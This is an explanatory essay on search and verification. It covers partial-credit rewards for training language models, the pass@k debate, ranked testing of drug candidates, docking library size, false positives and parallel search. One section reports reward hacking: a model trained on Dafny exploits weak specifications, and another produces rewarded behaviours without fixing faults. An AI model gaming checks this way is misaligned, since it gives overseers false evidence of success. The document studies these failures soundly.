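Partial credit made a very large difference for the unmodified model and almost none for the model that already succeeded a quarter of the time. The suppressed model's average dense reward climbed to about 0.6, so it learned many of the intermediate steps, but it never gave the correct answer. The experiment used one problem with a known solution for both training and testing. It shows that good partial credit can work, but writing such a reward for an unsolved problem would be much harder.

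Software tests offer a more practical source of partial credit. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks through the command line. The reward was the number of checks passed, divided by 20. They used the number rather than the share because harder tasks had more checks. Passing half the checks therefore earned 0.5 on a task with 20 checks, but 0.1 on a task with four.

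In an earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward, the model's score on 89 unseen tasks rose from 43.8 to 47.2 per cent. In the main run, which gave partial credit, it rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. The reward's contribution to the larger gain is unknown because the runs also differed in other ways that favoured the main run. It started from a model that had already learned from successful attempts, its critic had been trained in advance, and it used different tasks. Task selection alone seems to have mattered, since another run with partial credit on a larger, unfiltered set of tasks reached only 59.9 per cent.

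When nobody has written suitable checks, another model can estimate progress. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to grade each attempt on a 20-level scale. The score is the average of all the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, rather than the most likely grade. Two failed attempts then rarely receive exactly the same score, so a group of failures can still be informative. On one simulated robot task, the learner reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps than with a sparse reward, and its final success rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69. On mathematics problems, the reduction in steps was only about 1.1-fold. Even the larger gain is far below the more than hundredfold differences in the table of informative groups, because the sparse-reward learners in these tests were already succeeding.

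### Cheap ways to earn partial credit

A learner improves at whatever earns reward, which may not be what the designer wanted. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. They did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to prevent this. Their method assigns every state a *potential* Φ that estimates progress, and adds the change in Φ to the learner's reward at each step. (If later rewards count for less, the formula needs a small correction.) Over a whole episode, these bonuses add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. A cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing, because he loses while moving away from the goal what he gained while approaching it. If Φ is set to zero whenever an episode ends, every attempt from the same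 starting point receives the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

This protection makes the bonus less useful for group-based training. GRPO in its usual form compares only the total rewards of the attempts, so a bonus with the same total for every attempt cancels out when the group average is subtracted. A group in which every attempt failed is then as uninformative as it was without the bonus. To make such a group informative, some failed attempts must keep their partial credit, but a learner can then collect that credit without ever finishing the task.

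Verma's last SWE-bench run gave partial rewards for output length, the number of commands, and changing the code. These rewards made the groups informative again and kept the run stable, but none of them measured progress toward fixing the fault. The model produced more of the rewarded behaviors but repaired no more faults.

Exact criteria can have the same weakness. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets a written specification. The model earned full reward for a proof and partial reward for code that only compiled. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan inspected the answers to the five tasks that had logs and found the model exploiting weak specifications. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that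 the result be zero or more, so the model returned zero. Another, about the area of a farm, included a function that already computed the answer, and the model called it.

Tan removed tasks with poor specifications and trained again. The reward rose from 0.003 to a best of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. These rewards were much lower than before the filtering, which suggests that a good deal of the first improvement was false, but five logged tasks are too few to determine how much. A third experiment used a larger model and let it revise its program up to three times after reading the checker's error messages. The share of programs it could prove correct within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent.

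Partial credit can also hold a model back once it succeeds fairly often. In Clay and colleagues' film-line task, rewarding similar wording raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a sparse reward given only for the exact line. The sparse reward worked better for a model that already produced the line fairly often, probably because partial credit rewarded a near miss almost as much as the exact words. This suggests starting with partial credit and switching to the sparse reward once successes are common.

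### Can training go beyond the base model?

If a sparse reward only reinforces solutions that a model already finds occasionally, training may only reduce the number of attempts the model needs to find them. Yang Yue and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared trained models with their base models on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many.

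Training can help a model solve more problems with one attempt at each but fewer with many attempts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a base model has a 30 per cent chance per attempt on 60 of 100 problems, a 2 per cent chance on another 30, and no chance on the last ten. Training raises the 30 per cent chance to 90 per cent but lowers the 2 per cent chance to 0.1 per cent, because the model now relies more heavily on its most common methods. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 19 on average and the trained model 54. With 256 attempts at each, the averages are about 90 for the base model and 67 for the trained model.

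High values of k can make a base model look better than it is when answers are easy to guess. Answers in the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, so this is less of a concern for their results. Guessing matters much less for proofs and programs.

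Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had trained too briefly and on too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and took steps to keep its answers varied. The trained model beat its base model over a wide range of k, and solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were uneven, and broader training data may account for part of them.

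Problems that a model never solves at first are a more direct test. Jatin Prakash and Anirudh Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model to find paths through graphs, a task it never solved at the start. Several methods that used denser rewards or incentives for variety all failed. Adding easier graphs to the training set let the model eventually solve the hard ones. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) also reported success on families of programming problems that a base model had not solved in many attempts. They trained first with partial credit and then with a strict reward, which stayed near zero for a long time before rising abruptly.

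The disagreement continued into 2026. Verma's book has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", while Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it previously almost never produced. Their results support a weaker claim. The two models that partial credit helped began with success rates of 0.5 and 3.9 per cent, so both could already find the target by repeated sampling. The model that began with a success rate of zero on the competition problem never reached the answer, even with partial credit.

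Another of their experiments shows that a model's scores can rise without it discovering anything. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, and its accuracy still rose. They attribute this to the training reinforcing answers the model already preferred, which in its case were often correct. After the same training, another model, OLMo 3, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on school mathematics.

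Part of the dispute is about what "beyond" means. A language model normally gives every text some probability, however small, so no solution is strictly outside its range. Zero successes in 10,000 samples, the number Clay and colleagues drew for the film line, show only that the chance of success is probably below 0.03 per cent. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, the model has discovered it for practical purposes, even though the base model could in principle have produced it.

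Whether training can find a solution therefore also depends on the size of the run. Yang and colleagues' main run had 110 steps of 512 attempts each, or 56,320 attempts in total. If every task had a one-in-a-million chance of success and the reward were sparse, a run of that size would have a 5.5 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and a run ten times larger would have a 43 per cent chance. At one in a trillion, even a run a thousand times larger would have less than a 0.01 per cent chance, and learning could start only with easier tasks, demonstrations or partial credit.

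## Ranking candidates and testing them

A training run can include tens of thousands of attempts because a computer needs little computation to make and check each one. A chemist testing whether molecules block an enzyme must first have each one made, and can rarely afford to test more than a few hundred. Searches with expensive tests usually have two stages. A prediction that takes little computation ranks a very large number of candidates, and the expensive test then checks the ones near the top.

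### How far down the list to test

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model this kind of search economically in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. A predictor assigns each candidate a probability q of passing the test. A success is worth 1, and each test costs c. The searcher sorts the candidates from most to least likely to pass. The economists call the sorted list of probabilities a *hazard function*, a term from the study of survival times, because it gives the chance that the search ends at each place if every candidate above it has failed.

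The best plan is to test down the list and stop at the first success, or when q falls below c. If n candidates are worth testing, then

- the chance of success is F = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)
- the average number of tests is D = 1 + (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + …, with n terms in all
- the expected profit is F − cD.

Suppose a company has six candidate drugs. A working drug is worth $100 million, and a test costs $10 million. A rough predictor gives the candidates chances of 25, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 8 per cent. Tests of the first five would return at least their cost on average, but a test of the sixth would return only $8 million. A better predictor gives chances of 50, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 per cent. It separates the good candidates from the bad ones more clearly, but both lists add up to 90 per cent because better prediction doesn't create more working drugs.

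| Predictor | Cost of a test | Candidates worth testing | Chance of success | Average number of tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | $10 million | 5 | 60% | 3.3 | $26.5 million |
| Better | $10 million | 3 | 64% | 1.9 | $45.0 million |
| Rough | $5 million | 6 | 63% | 3.7 | $44.3 million |
| Better | $5 million | 4 | 66% | 2.3 | $54.5 million |

In this example, the better predictor is worth about as much as halving the cost of a test.

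A better predictor can also make success less likely. Suppose it gives one candidate a 50 per cent chance and the other five 8 per cent each. Only the first is worth testing at $10 million, so the chance of success falls from 60 to 50 per cent, while the expected profit rises from $26.5 million to $40 million. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a better predictor improves success, speed and profit if the company still tests the same number of candidates and the search is more likely than before to have succeeded by each place on the list.

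If successes differ in value, long shots move up the list. Suppose two candidates cost $5 million each to test. One has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $100 million, and the other a 50 per cent chance of being worth $20 million, so each is worth $10 million on average before the cost of testing. If the company will use only the better of the two, testing the long shot first yields an average of $9.5 million after testing costs, compared with $9.0 million for testing the safer one first. The difference arises because a success with the long shot makes the second test unnecessary, but the long shot is still worth testing after a success with the safer candidate. The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general rule in 1979.

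A test can also be worth running because its result can improve the predictor. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes Eve, a laboratory robot built to look for treatments for tropical diseases. Eve first tests a random part of its stock of compounds, then fits a statistical model to the results and picks the next 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and those with the most uncertain predictions.

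The basic model of ranked search assumes that tests run one after another, although the paper presenting it also finds that running several at once is better when tests are slow. The model's stronger assumptions are that the predicted probabilities are correct and that a candidate that passes the test really works.

### Larger libraries of molecules

Chemists have directly tested whether ranking more candidates leads to more successes. They used *docking*, in which a program fits a model of each molecule into a pocket of a target protein and scores the fit. The molecules come from "make-on-demand" libraries, which list compounds that nobody has made yet but a supplier can make from building blocks it has in stock.

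Docking scores help predict which molecules will bind to a protein. In one experiment, chemists made 549 molecules from all levels of a list ranked by docking score and tested them on the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. The share that bound, which is a measured version of the hazard function, fell from between 22 and 26 per cent in the best-scoring groups to 12 per cent in a middle group and zero at the bottom.

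The best evidence on library size comes from AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics. Brian Shoichet's group in San Francisco and its collaborators have searched for AmpC inhibitors in libraries of 99 million, 1.7 billion and 13.2 billion molecules. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, report hit rates of 2, 25 and 37 per cent for the three. (The hit rate is the share of tested molecules that inhibit the enzyme.)

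These figures seem to conflict with earlier ones, mostly because of differences in what counts as a hit. The chemists who ran the first screen reported 5 inhibitors among 44 molecules, or 11 per cent. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (Liu, Mailhot and colleagues, 2025) reported only a twofold improvement from the first library to the second. Chemists measure an inhibitor's strength by its K_i, a concentration that is lower for stronger inhibitors. In the table below, a hit is any molecule with a K_i of up to about 400 micromolar. The middle row uses figures from *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on Liu and colleagues' work.

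| Library | Molecules tested | Inhibitors | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44% |

By this standard the hit rate doubled each time, first with a library 17 times larger and then with one 8 times larger. The abstract that gives 2, 25 and 37 per cent doesn't state a cut-off, but the cut-off must be stricter, since fewer of the same 241 molecules count as hits. One molecule in 44 is 2.3 per cent, so the figure for the smallest library probably comes from a single inhibitor.

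The measured hit rate also depends on how many molecules are tested. Five hits in 44 tests are compatible with a true hit rate of about 5 to 24 per cent. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 tested molecules, the hit rate became stable only with samples of several hundred. Testing more molecules also means including lower-ranked ones, which lowers the average hit rate. According to *Virtual screening. Validated*, choosing only 44 molecules from the larger screen gives a hit rate of 47.7 per cent, about four times that of the first screen.

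In the fairest comparison, Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 molecules from the library of 13.2 billion with the 187 best-scoring tested molecules from the library of 1.7 billion. The larger library, about eight times the size, gave 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar, about two and a half times the 11 from the smaller one. The strongest had K_i values of 0.22 and 0.86 micromolar.

Some of that gain may be due to the chemists rather than the library. They chose molecules partly by eye, and by the third screen they knew AmpC unusually well. In the D4 experiment, about 24 per cent of the molecules tested bound, whether chemists had picked them by eye or they had been picked by score alone. But 44 per cent of the hits picked by eye were strong binders, compared with 27 per cent of those picked by score alone. The chemists' experience may therefore have raised the number of strong inhibitors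 in particular. The same team ran the two latest screens with the same docking program, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The smallest library also differed from the others in more than size, because it contained only fairly light molecules. Isolating the effect of size would require several libraries of different sizes, all drawn at random from one collection and tested by people who didn't know which was which.

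### Why a thousandfold larger library is only somewhat better

Each tenfold increase in the size of a docking library improves the scores of its top few thousand molecules by roughly the same amount. The best of many random draws often improves this way as the number of draws grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a million molecules is typically about 4.75 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion is about 6, so docking a thousand times as many molecules moves the best score only about a quarter further from the average.

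Docking every molecule also takes a lot of computing, so chemists now add a still cheaper ranking before it. Mailhot and colleagues' program, ChemSTEP, assumes that similar molecules tend to get similar scores:

1. It docks a random sample of the library and works out which score would put a molecule in the top one in 250,000.
2. From the molecules that reach this score, it picks about 100 that are as different from each other as possible, called *beacons*.
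3. It finds about a million undocked molecules that most closely resemble any beacon, and docks them.
4. It picks new beacons from all the high scorers found so far and repeats the process.

One processor can compare two million pairs of molecules in a second, while preparing and docking a single molecule takes about 30 seconds.

In the library of 13.2 billion molecules, ChemSTEP had found half of the high scorers after docking about 0.03 per cent of the molecules, 80 per cent after 0.15 per cent, and 92 per cent after 0.5 per cent. Reaching 92 per cent took about fifteen times as much docking as reaching half. Of the 241 molecules that the chemists made and tested, ChemSTEP found 80 per cent within the first 0.5 per cent docked. A random search with the same amount of docking would have found about one.

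The percentages leave out the random starting sample. In the run used for the comparison of 187 molecules, ChemSTEP docked a starting sample of 132 million molecules and then 27 million more, which together made up about 1.2 per cent of the library. The sample was about five times larger than the method needs, and the required size doesn't grow with the library, so docking it would add relatively less work to a larger search. For a library of a trillion molecules, the researchers estimate that 5,000 processors could find half of the high scorers in under a month. At 30 seconds per molecule, the same processors would take about 190 years to dock the whole library.

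AmpC may be an easy case. In tests on eight older screens, ChemSTEP found 75 to 92 per cent of the high scorers, but only after docking 5 per cent of each library. The AmpC test was also partly simulated. The researchers docked only the 360 million negatively charged molecules, the kind that AmpC is known to bind, and gave all the others a bad score. The method should work less well where a small chemical change can eliminate a molecule's activity.

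ChemSTEP also inherits the errors of the docking score, since it searches for the molecules that docking would rank highest. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* measures how well several scores separate inhibitors from inactive molecules among 1,293 molecules tested on AmpC, 247 of which were inhibitors. If we pick one of each at random, docking ranks the inhibitor higher 76.5 per cent of the time. Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, two AI models that predict how molecules and proteins fit together, do so 68.1 and 60.5 per cent of the time. All these molecules had already scored well in docking, which makes them harder to separate than a random sample.

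### Errors collect at the top

Some molecules score extremely well only because the docking program made a mistake, such as assigning them the wrong electric charges. These artefacts are very rare, but they rise to the top of the list. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that outscores every genuine candidate. A library of a million then contains 10 of them, and a chemist who tests the top 100 wastes 10 tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, and all of the top 100 are artefacts. When chemists docked 1.3 billion molecules against another protein, the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98 of the top 100 had an incorrect chemical form.

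The simplest remedy is to test some lower-ranked candidates as well as the top scorers. In a simulation of large libraries, taking 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million, reduced the share of artefacts from 100 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. Mailhot and colleagues find that artefacts start to appear among the top-scoring one in a million, and that hit rates in earlier screens were highest at around the top one in 100,000. So a search that always takes the top candidate can get worse as it examines more candidates, even though the number of good ones keeps growing.

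### When almost every hit is false

Tests also flag some ordinary candidates by mistake. Suppose one candidate in a million is a target, and a test flags every target but also one in a thousand of the rest. Among a million candidates, it flags the one target and about 1,000 others, so only about one flagged candidate in a thousand is a target. If a faster machine screens a billion candidates with the same test, it flags 1,000 targets and about a million others. It finds more targets, but they make up the same share of the flagged candidates.

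In general, by Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged candidate is a target equal

the odds before the test × (the chance that the test flags a target) / (the chance that it flags a non-target).

The test in this example multiplies the odds by 1,000, from one in a million to one in a thousand. A second test of the same quality, if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, brings the odds to about even. A third such test brings them to about a thousand to one in favor.

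Williams and colleagues say drug screening needs a second stage because few compounds in any library work. Cheap tests therefore produce many false hits, and chemists have to retest the hits with slower and more expensive experiments. For its second stage, Eve retests each hit several times at different doses.

Repeating the same kind of test helps only with random errors. If a tenth of the original 1,000 false hits have a property that always produces a positive result, about 100 will survive any number of repeats, and the real target will be one of about a hundred remaining candidates. Removing these false hits takes a different kind of test. For example, chemists can screen a billion compounds by attaching a DNA label to each, mixing them all with a protein and reading the labels of those that stick. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, many of these hits show no activity when chemists make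 them again without the DNA, in some cases because the DNA itself was helping them bind.

False hits also limit how much money faster screening can save. Suppose screening costs one cent per candidate, checking a flagged one costs $100, and the screen wrongly flags one candidate in 1,000. Finding one target in a million then costs $10,000 for screening and about $100,000 for checking. Making screening a thousand times cheaper reduces the total of about $110,000 by about 9 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 10,000 instead reduces it to about $20,000.

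### Predictive validity against volume

Faster screening can also let a company be more selective, taking forward the best one in 10,000 candidates instead of the best one in 1,000. The gain depends on how closely the screening score follows the outcome that matters. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call this *predictive validity* and measure it as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

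Their basic model gives each candidate a score and a true quality. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is ρ. A candidate is a success if its quality exceeds a threshold, such as the standard regulators set for a new drug. The company takes forward only candidates whose scores exceed a second threshold, which it raises as it screens more candidates. The table uses the model to show what share of the chosen candidates succeed when one in 100 of all candidates would.

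| Predictive validity ρ | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

At a validity of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14 to 21 per cent, and raising the validity to 0.5 instead gives 23 per cent. At 0.2, even screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the success rate less than raising validity by 0.1 does. Screening more candidates helps more when validity is higher and when successes are rarer. If only one candidate in 100,000 would succeed, at a validity of 0.5, screening ten times as many candidates and raising validity by 0.1 each multiply the success rate by about 2.3.

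One good test can also be better than several mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley consider a search in which a tenth of all candidates are real successes and each test passes the top tenth of the candidates it receives. A single test with a validity of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each success it finds. Two tests with validities of 0.7 need 33, and three with validities of 0.6 need 70. Where there are several tests, they are as closely correlated with one another as with the outcome. Candidates chosen by the single good test are also more likely to succeed. Adding a test can even lower the success rate if its results correlate strongly with those of the previous test but only weakly with the final outcome.

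These results depend on the bell curves, under which being choosier always helps at least a little. This can fail when a few candidates have enormous errors in their scores, as with docking artefacts, because choosing only the very highest scores then selects for errors. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and found results that were often similar but sometimes different. The model also treats volume and validity as separate, whereas a company that replaces animal experiments with faster tests on isolated proteins may gain volume but lose validity.

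A high docking hit rate is only a first step by this standard. The AmpC experiments tested whether molecules inhibit an enzyme in a test tube, not whether they cure an infection, and 400 micromolar is very weak for a drug. More accurate docking predictions would not make binding itself a better predictor of a cure.

### Why new drugs became more expensive

Scannell and Bosley built their model to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop even as the tools for finding them improved greatly. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug roughly doubled every nine years, rising nearly a hundredfold in total. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and testing a library of compounds against a protein later became ten times cheaper.

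A modest fall in predictive validity could cancel such gains. In the table above, a company that takes the best one in 1,000 candidates with a validity of 0.5 succeeds 23 per cent of the time. If it screens a hundred times as many but the validity falls to 0.3, it succeeds 15 per cent of the time.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity fell because good tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. If an animal or laboratory test predicts well what will happen in patients, companies soon find good drugs for that disease and lose interest in finding more. The diseases that still need drugs are then the ones whose tests predict badly. Enthusiasm for fast tests on single molecules may have added to the decline.

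Higher standards could contribute to the same decline. Each good drug on the market raises the standard for the next one, which the model represents as a higher quality threshold. Successes then become rarer, and the same tests seem to perform worse.

This explanation is more specific than the common one that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely define the fruit, and may be using the costs they want to explain to judge which discoveries were easy.

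But their model shows only that a small fall in validity would be enough to explain the decline, not that validity fell. They think most people in drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 as small, or indistinguishable from experimental noise. To measure a correlation of about 0.4 to within 0.1, researchers would need roughly 270 candidates with known results in patients, which is a lot for any one test. This also makes it hard for a company to know whether a new screening method is worth buying, although it can easily check how many compounds the method screens in a day.

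### Language models with imperfect verifiers

Repeated sampling from a language model is also a search that generates candidates with little compute and then checks them. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, but in practice someone has to identify that attempt, usually with a verifier that makes mistakes.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

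p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so searching longer doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. With p = 1 per cent and f = 5 per cent, it is correct only 17 per cent of the time. A stronger model that is right 30 per cent of the time does better with a single attempt and no verifier.

Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) and tested it on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The usual tests for these problems miss some errors that a fuller set of tests exposes. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the usual tests but failed the fuller ones. As a result, even unlimited attempts by a weak model could not match one attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

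Uneven difficulty makes this worse. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 50 easy problems and a 0.1 per cent chance of solving each of 50 hard ones, and the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers. The model submits the first answer that passes, or nothing if none does.

| Maximum attempts per problem | Correct answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted |
|---|---|---|
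| 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 46 |

The extra attempts add about four correct answers and 41 wrong ones. Even ignoring the compute they use, they are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that when wrong answers do harm, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

Rejecting correct answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier wrongly rejects half of the correct answers at random, the model needs about twice as many attempts. But if it rejects every correct answer to a problem, no amount of search will appear to succeed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues checked 122 competition programming problems and found 35 for which the tests rejected at least some solutions that were supposed to be correct.

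Many verifiers score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, and the searcher takes the highest-scoring one. The results then resemble those of docking. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to score solutions to school mathematics problems. When they chose the best-scoring solution, accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to about 400, then began to fall, probably because the search was finding wrong solutions that the model scored highly. Brown and colleagues saw a plateau instead. On harder mathematics problems, increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, even with the selection method that gained most from the extra attempts.

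Later studies found the same problem in more elaborate searches. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Fei Yu, Yingru Li and Benyou Wang, 2025) tested using a verifier to discard unpromising solutions before the model had finished them. This did better than repeated sampling with few attempts but worse with many, partly because the verifier sometimes discarded every solution that would have led to a correct answer.

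Tests for real software are imperfect too. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) examined AI-generated repairs that the SWE-bench benchmark had counted as correct, and found that 7.8 per cent failed the developers' full set of tests.

Better verification can recover some of the lost value. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of many imperfect verifiers, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate. When they used the combined scores to choose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy averaged 87.7 per cent across several tests, about the same as o3-mini, a stronger model at the time. Each extra verifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the others. In mathematics, a formal proof checker avoids most of this difficulty, as long as the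 theorem is stated correctly.

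## Faster searchers and more searchers

Once a search has a reliable test, a faster searcher or additional searchers can run more trials in the same time. A thousand searchers can never beat one who works a thousand times faster and organises his work well, because he could do all their trials in turn. They can do much worse, since they may repeat one another's work or run trials that an earlier result would have ruled out.

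### Duplicated effort

Searchers who guess at random can work in parallel without losing efficiency. But if a thousand searchers all start at the top of the same ranked list, they check the same candidates at the same time and finish no sooner than one searcher would. Dividing the list among them makes the search nearly a thousand times faster.

Searchers who can't divide the list can still avoid most of the duplication by choosing at random. Suppose ten computers are looking for one of 51,200 equally likely combinations. A single computer that never repeats a combination needs 25,600 trials on average. Ten that divide the combinations among themselves need about 2,560 each. Ten that don't communicate, and each try the combinations in their own random order, need about 4,650 each. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, prove that random order is the best method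 without coordination when all combinations are equally likely. It takes at most about twice as long as a perfect division of the work.

A ranked list makes coordination more valuable. Korman and Rodeh describe a method for searchers who know only the order of the list. With ten searchers, each opens two random boxes from the first 11, then two new ones from the first 22, then two from the first 33, and so on. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, show that k searchers can achieve a speed-up of

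(k/4)(1 + 1/k)²

in this way, and that no method without coordination can guarantee more. Two searchers are only 1.125 times as fast as one, ten are about three times as fast, and a thousand are about 250 times as fast.

Random choice also protects against breakdowns. If one of ten computers stops without anyone noticing, a divided search has a 10 per cent chance of never finding the combination, but in a random search the other nine will still find it.

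Copies of one AI model fall between blind guessers and searchers with the same list. Their answers vary, but they all have the same preferences. Suppose there are 1,000 possible approaches to a problem, and each copy has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one of the same ten favourites. A thousand copies that choose independently will try only about 105 different approaches. If somebody assigned one approach to each copy, they would try all 1,000. (The repeated attempts aren't always wasted, since one copy may succeed with an approach that another got wrong.)

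Research teams can have the same problem, because people in one field learn similar ideas about what is promising. Teams also often can't see what others have ruled out. Agrawal and colleagues note that failed results tend to stay in laboratory notebooks, partly because journals prefer successes.

### Searching outward from one place

Some searchers must travel before they can search, and extra searchers can't share that journey. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *The ANTS Problem*, study k searchers who leave a nest and look for a target at an unknown distance D on a square grid. They move one step at a time and can't communicate. Even with perfect coordination, the time they need is at least of the order of

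D + D²/k.

The first term is the time to walk to the target, and the second is the time each searcher needs to cover its share of the area. *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication* (Feinerman, Korman and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof that the average time must be at least D²/4k. Suppose it were less. In twice the average time, k searchers would visit fewer than D²/2 points, less than half of those within distance D. Some point would therefore have a less than 50% chance of being visited by then. If the target were there, the average time would be longer than we supposed, a contradiction.

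The table compares the two ways to search more when the target is 1,000 steps away. It leaves out constant factors.

| Increase in search | Time with that many searchers | Time with one searcher that much faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1,000-fold | 2,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,001 | 1 |

The first thousand searchers together do almost as well as the single faster searcher, but the rest hardly help, because no searcher can reach the target in fewer than 1,000 steps.

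Searchers who know roughly how many they are can come within a constant factor of this limit without communicating. If they don't know, they can't tell how thoroughly to search near the nest, because a small group has to cover that area carefully and a large group would waste most of its effort doing so. Not knowing the number of searchers, k, slows the search by a factor that grows slightly faster than the logarithm of k. A very rough estimate of k avoids this slowdown, and for up to 1,024 searchers the nearest power of two is enough. Desert ants rarely communicate outside the nest, but Feinerman and Korman suggest that they could get such an estimate before they leave.

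### Trials that build on earlier ones

In a search that learns from its results, trials run at the same time can't use one another's scores. An example is the single-bit hill-climber on the 100-bit OneMax problem, where the score is the number of correct bits. If it starts with 50 wrong bits, and in each round tries several random flips of its current string and keeps the best result, it needs the following numbers of rounds.

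| Trials per round | Average rounds | Total trials | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 450 | 1 |
| 10 | 78 | 775 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 51 | 5,100 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 50 | unlimited | 9.0 |

Each round corrects at most one bit, so the climber needs at least 50 rounds. Making each trial a hundred times faster would speed up the search a hundredfold, but running a hundred trials at once speeds it up only ninefold.

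A climber that flips several bits at a time can do better, but its speed is also limited. In *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, Lehre and Sudholt (2019) study methods that make each new candidate by changing one earlier candidate, without favouring any position or bit value. On strings of n bits, with λ trials per round, the number of rounds such a method needs is at least proportional to n/ln λ. Raising λ from a thousand to a million therefore only halves this minimum.

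Lehre and Sudholt define a *cut-off point* as the largest number of simultaneous trials for which the speed-up can stay proportional to the number of trials. On OneMax, the cut-off grows only a little faster than the logarithm of n. On the needle problem, there is practically no cut-off, because a failed trial gives the searcher almost no information.

The limit also depends on the method. A searcher who scores a 100-bit string and all 100 of its one-bit variants at once can work out every correct bit and submit the target in the second round. Lehre and Sudholt's limit doesn't cover this method because the method combines information from many candidates. How well a search can run in parallel therefore depends partly on whether someone can find a way to plan its trials in advance.

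### Restarts

A hundred searchers are sometimes more than a hundred times faster than one. This can happen when running times have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few extremely long runs dominate the average. Suppose a program that makes random choices has a 10 per cent chance of finishing in one hour and otherwise takes 1,000 hours.

| Search | Average time |
|---|---|
| One computer | 900 hours |
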